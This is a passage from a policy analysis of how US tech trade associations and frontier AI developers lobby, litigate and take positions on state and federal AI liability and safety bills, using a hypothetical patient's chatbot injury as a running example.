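Model bills give legislators an alternative to a bill the industry dislikes. The American Legislative Exchange Council, where state legislators and companies write model bills together, once named NetChoice its private-sector member of the year, according to NetChoice's *About Us*. NetChoice also led a 30-state campaign for new laws on access to dead people's online accounts. A group that can run such a campaign on a narrow issue could also run one for a liability shield.

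Associations also produce or pay for research. CCIA's research centre drew on eight surveys of more than 18,000 Americans and found that 75% of adults had used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier. Such a figure helps persuade legislators that voters like the product, but it doesn't measure how often the product injures people, which matters more for a liability rule.

Some research comes from think tanks that the industry helps to fund. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among the donors that gave the think tank more than $10,000 in a year, along with "ITIC", apparently the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). Gifts of that size don't show that donors dictate its conclusions. But ITIF and ITI both signed a Supreme Court brief that Chamber of Progress (2023) filed for NetChoice, so the brief's twelve signatures don't represent twelve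 independent opinions.

That filing was an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who isn't a party to the case. An association uses one to warn the court about consequences for companies outside the case, but it can also help a member directly. When the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, all partly funded by Amazon, filed the joint *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023). Associations also file with groups that aren't industry lobbies. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) supported the defendants in a copyright case over AI training. The foundation is a digital-rights group, and its own lawyers represented both organisations.

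### Suing in the association's own name

An association can also go to court as the claimant. The Supreme Court set the conditions in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), in which a body representing Washington's apple growers challenged a North Carolina rule on the labels of apple crates. An association has standing, the right to bring the case, if it meets three conditions:

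1. At least one of its members could have sued on its own.
2. The interests it wants to protect are relevant to its purpose.
3. Neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part.

If a state required every chatbot to show a state-written warning and let users sue when it was missing, an association could meet the first condition by naming a member that would have to change its product. Cleland listed NetChoice's members for the court to meet this condition. A group that exists to promote free enterprise online could easily meet the second.

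The third condition, that members need not take part in the lawsuit themselves, limits which claims an association can bring. A claim that no company can lawfully be required to show the warning needs few facts about any one company, but a claim that the law is unconstitutional as applied to a particular chatbot needs evidence about how that chatbot works, which only the developer has. In September 2025, a federal appeals court held that NetChoice couldn't challenge California's law on "addictive" feeds as applied to particular companies, because whether a feed expresses anything depends on how each company designed its algorithm. A company that sues through an association largely keeps its engineers and documents out of court, but it must rely on broader claims, which are harder to win.

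NetChoice has sued more often than any other group in the table. On 13 November 2026 it sued New York over state-written warnings on websites, as Foster announced in *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026). Its website listed 27 cases in 18 states at the time, four of them with CCIA as its partner. The results are mixed. An early suit blocked a Maine law on minors, and the state then repealed it. In 2018 the Supreme Court sided with South Dakota on the kind of internet sales tax that NetChoice had fought in several states. In 2024 the Court sent the challenges to Florida's and Texas's content-moderation laws back to the lower courts, saying those courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. A judge struck down Arkansas's 2023 age-verification law in March 2025.

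A court victory can also give companies a reason to join a trade association. In 2025 a federal judge blocked Mississippi's age-verification law only for certain NetChoice members, though an appeals court soon put his order on hold. Free riding weakens lobbying campaigns, but if courts limit relief in this way, companies can't benefit from an association's lawsuit without joining.

Few of these cases concern AI, and none challenges an AI liability rule. Such challenges also work best against new statutes that regulate speech. Ruth's claim rests on ordinary negligence and product law, so an association would have no statute to challenge. It could at most file an amicus brief supporting the developer.

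### The letter against New York's RAISE Act

On 12 May 2025, with a month of the session left, a coalition wrote to New York's legislative leaders to oppose the RAISE Act, a bill to set safety duties for frontier AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) named Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA, CCIA and the think tank R Street among the signers. They objected mainly that the bill would impose a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" on developers of generative AI.

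Four industry groups signed the letter, so no developer had to sign it individually. According to membership records, Google belonged to three of the groups, Meta to at least one, OpenAI only to BSA, and Anthropic to none. A legislator who took the letter as the view of the whole industry would have given Google too much weight and missed Anthropic's absence. A group's signature is also little evidence that any particular member supported the letter, since a company may have opposed it in committee or never read it.

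The legislature passed the bill that June despite the letter, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies also lobbied the governor, so it is unclear how much the coalition contributed to the changes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The attorney general enforces the act, and it gives people like Ruth no right to sue.

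### Joint briefs for OpenAI and Anthropic

Associations have also filed joint briefs in cases that could decide what AI developers owe. In August 2025, CCIA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association asked an appeals court to undo an order that let authors sue Anthropic as a class. CCIA (2025) said the order threatened "the growth of the entire artificial intelligence industry". Combining many small claims into one suit can greatly increase a company's potential liability. A month later, before the appeals court had ruled, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

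In 2026, CCIA, NetChoice and TechNet filed a brief together again, this time in a case about OpenAI's training on copyrighted material. Google belongs to all three groups and competes with OpenAI for nearly every customer, but it had good reason to pay for the brief because a ruling that training infringes copyright would expose Google to liability too. Other members had less reason to pay, such as Netflix, a NetChoice member whose business depends on copyright.

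Rivals can defend a company through a trade association without endorsing it, as they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though that dispute wasn't about liability. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. ITI objected to the designation in a letter of 4 March 2026 that didn't name Anthropic (Reuters, *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight*, 2026). ITI's chief executive wrote that the government typically reserves such measures for foreign adversaries (Reuters, *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon AI safeguards clash*).

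ITI, CCIA, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association then filed a brief in a federal court in California, which TechNet (2026) announced on 16 March. TechNet later announced another brief from the same four groups in the appeals court in Washington. The groups argued about procurement rules and the harm to other suppliers, and did not need to take a side on Anthropic's limits. This made the briefs easier for OpenAI to accept. OpenAI belonged to both ITI and TechNet, had just signed its own classified deal with the Pentagon, and was also saying publicly that Anthropic didn't deserve the label.

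NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association, which had both consistently applauded the Trump administration's AI framework, made no statement on the dispute, according to *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech* (Lee, 2026). Neither has explained why. They may have wanted to keep the White House's goodwill, or their members may have cared less about military contracts. Either way, Anthropic couldn't count on the associations that had supported AI developers in the copyright cases once its opponent was the federal government.

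## What do the associations argue against AI liability bills, and do the arguments hold?

Trade associations make their case against AI liability rules most fully in letters to state legislators. In 2026 they sent such letters about five state bills. The Rhode Island and Maryland bills would have made developers strictly liable to the people their systems injured. A New York bill originally gave injured people a right to sue, but that right seems to have been removed before the bill passed. The Connecticut and Florida bills mostly regulated chatbots directly, but the associations used many of the same arguments against them.

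### Rhode Island and Maryland

Rhode Island's H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would have made developers liable for injuries "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", but only where the AI did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. A developer would not have been liable if the user, or a business that had modified the system, intended that conduct or negligently caused it. Nor would it have been liable if it proved that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job.

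This would help Ruth Alder, the invented patient whose chat assistant wrongly approved ibuprofen, somewhat. A nurse who gave her the same advice would probably be negligent, so Ruth wouldn't have to prove how likely a bleed was or what a medication filter cost. But the developer could reply that her home-care agency caused the bad answer by adding its own instructions and never turning the filter on. If the court agreed, she would be left with an ordinary negligence claim.

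On 1 April, TechNet (2026) asked the House Judiciary Committee to hold the bill. It called strict liability unprecedented for AI and said lawmakers typically reserve it for inherently dangerous activities. It objected to treating anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. It also wanted the committee to delete a presumption that an AI system had the state of mind a human would have had when acting the same way.

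The claim about precedent is too strong. Strict product liability covers ordinary household goods, and an employer is liable for an employee's careless act at work, however good the training. H 8052 resembles the employer's rule because it starts from conduct that would be wrongful in a person. TechNet also called the bill's defences narrow, but meeting the human standard of care would have been an absolute defence even to claims under existing law. A developer that ignored a known fault could have used that defence against a negligence suit if its system had still performed as well as a careful human. TechNet did not mention that the bill would have shielded developers from liability in this way. The defences also refer to a "covered model", a term the bill never defines.

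The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) told the committee that the bill covered harm to "non-users". The previous year's version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), has that limit, but the 2026 text does not, so the coalition seems to have described the wrong bill. A committee recommended holding the 2025 version for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). The 2026 version probably stalled too, since the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026) listed no action after its introduction as of June.

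Maryland's HB 1250 went further and would have treated every chatbot as a product, making both developers and operators strictly liable for harm to users, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). For knowing violations, courts could have added punitive damages of up to three times the actual damages. The bill also restricted advertising based on chat logs and required monthly safety tests.

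In its testimony of 3 March, CCIA (2026) said the bill would hold providers liable even when they had taken every possible precaution, and some providers might stop serving Maryland residents. It also said the bill conflicted with a state privacy act that had taken effect only the previous October. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists insurers, retailers and film studios as opponents alongside CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The Maryland Bankers Association signed up twice, once against the bill and once in favour with amendments.

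HB 1250 seems to have died in committee, though its final outcome is unclear. LegiPlex's *Maryland House Bill HB1250* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction. HB 952, a narrower bill on companion chatbots, got further. LegiPlex's *Maryland House Bill HB952* (2026) records a favourable committee report on 20 March and no action after 23 March. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 952* still treated a chatbot as a product for certain lawsuits.

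### New York, Connecticut and Florida

New York's S 9051 sought to ban chatbot features that legislators considered unsafe for users under 18, such as simulated friendship. The January version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), let anyone injured by a violation sue for actual and punitive damages, the company's profits and legal fees. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm and the user then self-harmed, the court would presume that the chatbot had contributed unless the company proved otherwise. Because causation is so hard to prove in AI cases, this presumption might have helped families more than the punitive damages.

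In February CCIA (2026) criticized the right to sue, and in May the Business Council of New York State (2026) said this right would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), an explainer by supporters of the bill, describes the 19 May version as enforced by the attorney general. When CCIA (2026) asked Governor Kathy Hochul for a veto on 1 July, it no longer mentioned private suits and objected to the definitions, the age limit and the overlap with an existing law on AI companions.

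Hochul signed the bill on 28 October. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that the attorney general's office can sue violators. The associations failed to stop the bill but seem to have got rid of the part that mattered most for liability, though it is unknown how much their letters contributed to the change.

Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), regulates AI subscriptions, companions and hiring tools, and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Several sections expressly rule out private suits. The section on minors' AI companions lacks that wording, though it too gives enforcement "solely" to the attorney general. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads that section as allowing private suits, while Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes the law as leaving enforcement to the attorney general.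 The word "solely" favours the second reading, but a family's lawyer could argue that the omission allows private suits.

CCIA opposed SB 5 at a March hearing and asked for a veto in May, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Governor Ned Lamont still signed the bill.

Florida's SB 482 would have given parents control over children's use of AI and restricted the use of people's likenesses. CCIA objected in a letter to the bill's "broad and imprecise definitions" (CBS News, *Tech group battling Florida's social media laws*). The state senate passed the bill 35–2, but it died in the house (Florida Senate, 2026). The senate passed a refiled version 37–1 in April (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*), but the house blocked that too.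 News From The States reported that Speaker Daniel Perez cited the White House's position on AI, which may have mattered more than CCIA's complaints about wording.

### Does existing law suffice?

In January, CCIA (2026) told New York senators that consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and product liability laws already govern AI, and that new laws should address only proven gaps. This argument holds only if existing law reaches AI companies and injured people can use it.

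The first argument is partly true, since Ruth can sue today. But defendants can still dispute in court whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product. Legislators could test the associations by proposing a one-clause bill stating that a chatbot is a product. If product law already covers chatbots, the bill would add almost nothing to the industry's liability.

The second is much weaker, as Ruth's trouble in proving the chance of a bleed showed. CCIA makes a better argument, that legislating too early is risky. It pointed out that rules written around two-factor login codes could have blocked passkeys, a later and safer technology. That is a good reason to avoid detailed design rules, but a liability rule is more flexible because it makes the company pay for harm and lets it decide on the engineering.

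### Are the definitions too broad?

The associations argue that the bills' definitions are too broad, and often they are. As introduced, New York's bill treated a chatbot's use of "I", "my" and "me" to describe itself as an unsafe feature. Maryland's bill covered any generative AI system that holds an adaptive conversation, which helps explain why bankers and retailers came to the hearing. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, said several categories in the signed New York law were broadly worded or undefined, Boston 25 News reported.

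Some of the associations' examples are weak. CCIA warned that S 9051 could catch customer-service chatbots and productivity tools, but the bill's January version exempted chatbots used solely for customer service or employee productivity. Unless legislators later removed that exemption, the warning was wrong. CCIA also said that the bill "completely ignores" New York's existing companion law. The January version expressly left that law in force, though companies would have had two sets of rules to follow.

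As a fix, CCIA proposed protecting only children under 13, which would leave out many of the teenagers whose cases prompted such bills. Narrower drafting is possible. Connecticut's law, for example, lists seven exclusions from its definition of an AI companion, including video-game characters and customer-service bots.

### Do private suits help victims or lawyers?

The associations worry that private suits would push companies to settle weak claims. Suppose a claim has a one-in-ten chance of winning $20,000, and defending it to trial costs $150,000. The claim is worth $2,000 on average, but the company saves money by settling for $10,000. A lawyer who settles hundreds of these claims can make a good living while each client gets little. A large developer can absorb the costs, but CCIA said that small companies could be "sued out of existence".

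Maryland's bill was open to this objection because it let anyone "affected by a violation" sue and imposed many duties, including displaying warnings in a set form. The associations also opposed New York's original bill, even though it limited suits to people who had suffered an injury, which would have excluded many of the weakest claims.

Leaving all enforcement to the attorney general also has problems. Maryland's analysts expected enforcement of HB 1250 to require five new staff, including two assistant attorneys general, at a cost of about $522,900 in the first year. Those two lawyers would have covered every chatbot in the state. Any civil penalty not payable to an affected person would have gone to a fund for mental-health workers, so the state could win a penalty against a company without the victim being compensated.

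### Can developers foresee what users do?

CCIA compared a developer to an engine maker, saying that if a mechanic modifies the engine and it explodes, the mechanic is liable. TechNet argued that under H 8052, a developer that released an open model could be held liable for harm caused by a version it had never seen.

The comparison works well for an open model that someone else retrains, since the original developer can neither monitor nor fix it. It doesn't fit Ruth's case well, because nobody retrained the model she used, and the developer had built the medication filter and left it off. Developers can know that patients will ask about drugs without predicting individual conversations. CCIA also told New York that liability should fall on "the party best positioned to prevent harm", which in Ruth's case could well be the developer.

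H 8052 already excused the developer when someone downstream was negligent or intended the AI's conduct. In the remaining cases, nobody downstream had carelessly caused the injury, so either the developer or the victim has to bear the loss. TechNet acknowledged the exception but didn't explain why the victim should bear the loss in those cases.

Connecticut gave developers more protection. Its companion rules don't cover a company that supplies a model to others, to the extent that the company doesn't solely determine how the model reaches users. If a state applied the same exclusion to injury claims, Ruth could sue only the agency, which might be bankrupt.

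### Are fifty state regimes unworkable?

A developer usually serves the same model in every state, so conflicting design rules are a real problem. One state could require a disclosure that another forbids. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

Liability rules conflict less, because a developer facing negligence in one state and strict liability in its neighbour can comply with both by paying the judgments each imposes. Manufacturers already face such differences, for example in how much a victim's own fault reduces her damages. But they still pay for legal advice and insurance in every state, and a developer might change its product nationwide because of one strict state, whose legislators the rest of the country did not elect.

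The associations also warn that a state with strict rules will put its own AI companies at a disadvantage. Under New York's January bill, however, liability depended on where the user was. A developer in Manhattan and one in San Francisco would have had the same duties to a teenager in Buffalo, and neither could have avoided them by moving its office. Residents face more risk than local developers, because companies could withdraw from the state. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce predicted that the first effect of HB 1250 would be fewer useful AI tools for Marylanders. CCIA gave a similar warning but did not estimate how large claims would have to be for leaving to make sense.

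### Does liability slow innovation?

TechNet said that imposing liability regardless of care removes the incentive to invest in safety. Ruth's case shows why this is wrong for a company that can pay its judgments. If the yearly chance of a $1 million bleed is 40%, a strictly liable developer turns on its $300,000 filter, because paying for the harm would cost more on average. If the chance is 20%, it leaves the filter off and pays for any bleed that occurs. Under a negligence rule that courts apply perfectly, it would make the same two choices, but at 20% Ruth would bear the loss. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to find out what the chance is, even if no claimant could prove it.

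A better version of the objection is that a developer offering a free chatbot pays for the harm it does under strict liability but can't charge users for most of the good it does. The developer might therefore withdraw a service that helps far more people than it hurts. Rose (2026), a privacy campaigner who testified for H 8052, thought the technology's newness was a reason for accountability in court, because its risks are substantial.

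Research on other industries partly supports both sides. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products. Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation where costs were low or moderate, and with less where they were very high. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

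*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) studied states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. The limits were associated with fewer medical-device patents, especially in fields where malpractice claims were most common. One explanation is that doctors who are less afraid of lawsuits buy fewer devices that make treatment safer.

The same economists found the opposite effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). They studied a surge in liability risk for companies that supplied polymers to makers of medical implants. Patenting of implants fell sharply, while patenting of the polymers didn't change significantly. A frontier model resembles those polymers, since many small companies build on it and each may bring its supplier little revenue and a lot of legal risk. This is probably the best evidence for the associations, and it bears most directly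 on bills like H 8052 that place liability on the original developer. Neither TechNet's Rhode Island letter nor CCIA's Maryland testimony cites it. CCIA cited its own published guide for its claim about competitiveness.

These studies measured medical devices and manufactured goods, so they can't show at what level of liability AI developers would cut back. They do undermine the claim that more liability means less innovation, because the effect depends on the size of the expected costs and on who in the supply chain pays them.

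### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by the end of 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he attributes to faster adoption of AI.

The tax figure depends on three assumptions: that state laws substantially slow adoption, that preemption would remove the delay, and that faster adoption would raise productivity and taxable income. If the government collected 17 cents of each extra dollar of output (an illustrative rate), $561 billion in revenue would require about $3.3 trillion of extra output. If state laws delayed adoption only half as much as assumed and the other effects shrank in proportion, the revenue would be about $280 billion. Broadband Breakfast notes that the assumptions about adoption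 and productivity are CCIA's own and that no independent estimate supports them.

Even if the total were right, it wouldn't show what a liability bill like H 8052 would cost, because it covers state AI laws in general. It also counts only effects on the federal budget, which leaves out most of what injured people lose. Some of those losses would fall on the budget anyway. Ruth is 71, so if neither company pays her $400,000 in medical bills, Medicare will probably pay much of them.

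## Have frontier AI developers acted together or split?

Frontier developers have also spoken in their own names. On the few liability bills where several did so, they disagreed. They agreed most easily on an Illinois safety law that gives injured people no new way to sue. They have said nothing publicly about most of the federal bills that would change who pays for harm.

### California's SB 1047

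In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. The final version would have required their developers to take reasonable care to keep a model from causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If a violation led to deaths or lost property, the attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

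The bill gave victims no right to sue under it, but it might have helped them sue for negligence. Someone poisoned by a stranger who used a model to make the poison must first persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty of care. They would have had a good argument for that duty if a statute required developers to protect the public from exactly that harm.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all wrote letters against California's SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024 that Congress should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Meta objected that a company releasing an open model would take on legal risk for what other people did with it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on X that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill.

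Anthropic took a middle position. In July it offered to support the bill if lawmakers dropped a planned state agency and stopped the attorney general from suing over inadequate precautions before anyone had been hurt. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators adopted many of these changes, and in August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain.

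Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before harm occurred, and was willing to rely on liability afterwards. It may have sincerely thought this was the better policy. But it had also published a detailed safety policy the year before, so a rule that treats a good plan as evidence of care would suit it.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, a commentary hostile to the bill, criticized it for basing liability on "ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards". Investors, trade associations and several members of Congress had also opposed it, so it is hard to tell how much the developers' letters mattered. A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It required large developers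 to publish safety plans but dropped the duty of reasonable care.

### A liability shield in Illinois

By contrast, Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have limited developers' liability. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026. A frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a transparency report at release. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. In either case, the harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

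SB 3444 would have shielded AI developers from negligence claims only over their worst accidents. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, carelessly misreads the results and releases the model, and 140 people die. Under ordinary law, their families could sue for negligence. Under SB 3444, if the developer had published its documents and followed its protocol, the families would have had to prove recklessness, which usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. If the same mistake had killed or seriously injured 99 people and done less than $1 billion of damage, the shield would not have applied and every family could have sued for negligence.

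The conditions were also easy to meet. The bill listed what a protocol must describe but set no minimum safety standard for the practices described. A developer could skip the documents for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

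OpenAI had asked for something like the last of these in March 2025, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that companies that voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute review their models could receive "liability protections including preemption" (Insurance Journal, 2025). In April 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes WIRED's judgement that OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could have made AI companies liable. The WIRED report also quoted Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, who said that 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The result might have been lower if the question had described the conditions, because "exempt" is a leading word.

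Anthropic opposed the bill within days. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said that good legislation should "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Weil is not neutral, since he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, but the bill's text supports him on this point.

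WIRED named Google, xAI and Meta among the companies the shield would probably have covered, but none of the three is known to have taken a public position on it. If they wanted the shield, they could let OpenAI pay for the lobbying and take the criticism, as Olson would have predicted. Alternatively, they may have disliked the bill or expected it to fail.

### OpenAI's change of position

In mid-May, OpenAI disowned the main provision of the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, but had been "silent" on the safe harbour, which some people had taken as an endorsement. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* first made the testimony public. A couple of weeks later, WIRED's *Illinois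 Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported Lehane's explanation that OpenAI's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the safe harbour.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The duties to publish a protocol and a report existed only as conditions for the shield, so removing the shield would have left almost nothing to support. Transformer reported that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", and the company had asked for liability protections the year before. OpenAI more likely wanted the shield, or at least didn't mind it, and gave it up when the publicity turned bad. Its new position still has some value, because any legislature can now quote its testimony rejecting the shield.

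SB 3444 never got a committee vote. Its deadline moved four times before the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### The bill both companies supported

While OpenAI was backing the shield, Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) describes a duty for frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. According to Munis, it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That liability rule would have covered harms much more common than engineered pandemics.

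The bill's frontier-safety part passed in a different form as SB 315, which seems to no longer include the liability for harm to children. SB 315 applies to developers with at least $500 million in revenue that train very large models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay an outside auditor to check that they follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation. Legislators also added a clause to specify that the bill gives private citizens no way to sue (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

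OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's frontier AI safety bill. The state Senate passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

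SB 315 does little for people like Ruth Alder or the families of the 140. They can still bring ordinary claims, whereas SB 3444 would have barred the families' claims. An audit finding that a developer had ignored its own framework could help them prove negligence, if a court let the jury see it. Otherwise the law left liability unchanged, which both companies could accept.

The developers' trade associations were less willing to support the Illinois bill requiring third-party safety audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to TechNet according to the latest membership records, yet TechNet's representative told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. On the day the House voted, Chamber of Progress, which Google helps to fund, asked legislators to reject the bill. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED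 that the regime would be "all liability and no standards", although the bill rules out private suits. Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately reply when NBC News asked for their views (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*).

Google's proposals are closer to SB 315 than Chamber of Progress's letter suggests. By November, Google was proposing annual audits of whether a company had followed its own stated process, though it wanted established audit firms to do them and companies to have extra procedural protections.

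SB 315's $500 million threshold exempts small developers, so the law's burden falls on the two leading companies that endorsed it and a few others of similar size, such as Google and Meta. This counts against reading the endorsements as an attempt to raise rivals' costs, the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described.

### Silence on the federal liability bills

None of the five frontier developers is known to have publicly supported or opposed any of four federal proposals that would change who pays for harm from AI. The four include the AI LEAD Act (the product-liability bill) and the RISE Act (Senator Lummis's safe-harbour bill).

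The third is Senator Josh Hawley's plan for AI agents, which he set out in September 2026. It would make developers liable for agents they design recklessly, and users liable for deploying them recklessly. MeriTalk reported that prosecutors could also charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. SB 3444 also used a recklessness standard, but it would have taken away an existing claim from families who could prove only negligence. Hawley's plan, as reported, would add a federal claim for recklessness and leave state negligence law alone. The bill he later introduced with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, sets a standard closer to negligence.

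Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the fourth proposal, a draft called the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). For example, it might help a hospital if a stranger's agent wiped its records. Such a claimant has no contract with the developer, so it can't have signed away its rights, but it may struggle to show that the developer owed it a duty.

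The companies may be silent because they think these bills won't pass, or because they prefer to let trade associations speak for them. Public records don't show which. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but don't require it to say which side it took.

### What the companies say about federal preemption

Developers have said more about preemption, which could wipe out a state liability rule that no company had managed to defeat.

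Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act together. In May, Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by November Trahan was reworking the act to displace only less stringent state laws, and that Obernolte hadn't accepted the changes. Such a clause would probably still let a state adopt a strict liability law like the one Rhode Island considered, while a moratorium worded broadly enough would prevent it.

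Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes this account to Reuters, which relied on aides and a lobbyist. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell whether victims would be able to sue over a breach of that duty.

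Anthropic has drafted its own AI bill. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, drawing on Politico, reports that the bill would allow the government to block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of doing $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring the case, and only in one federal court in Washington. Truthout considers the bill lax. Anthropic replied that it reflected proposals it had advocated publicly since June. As reported, the draft covers when the government may stop a model but doesn't settle who should pay for harm the government fails to prevent.

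*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of four frontier developers and Microsoft. Anthropic opposes federal preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. OpenAI, which asked for preemption in 2025, now treats state laws as a bridge to a national standard. Google has taken no explicit position on preemption. In its statement, Meta rejects review of models before release and doesn't mention outside audits, and the comparison lists no view on preemption for it. The paper's chart lists no proposal from any of the five companies on who should compensate injured people, although their statements cover subjects as varied as licensing, whistleblowers and treaties with China.

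OpenAI's idea is called reverse federalism. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) cites the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as steps towards a common baseline. In each state, the attorney general enforces the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI has also backed youth protections but had said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal sanctions. It also argues that large developers already do everything OpenAI wants Congress to require, while a smaller company would need a new department to comply. The strength of this objection depends on whether Congress copies Illinois's revenue threshold.

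### Rival super PACs

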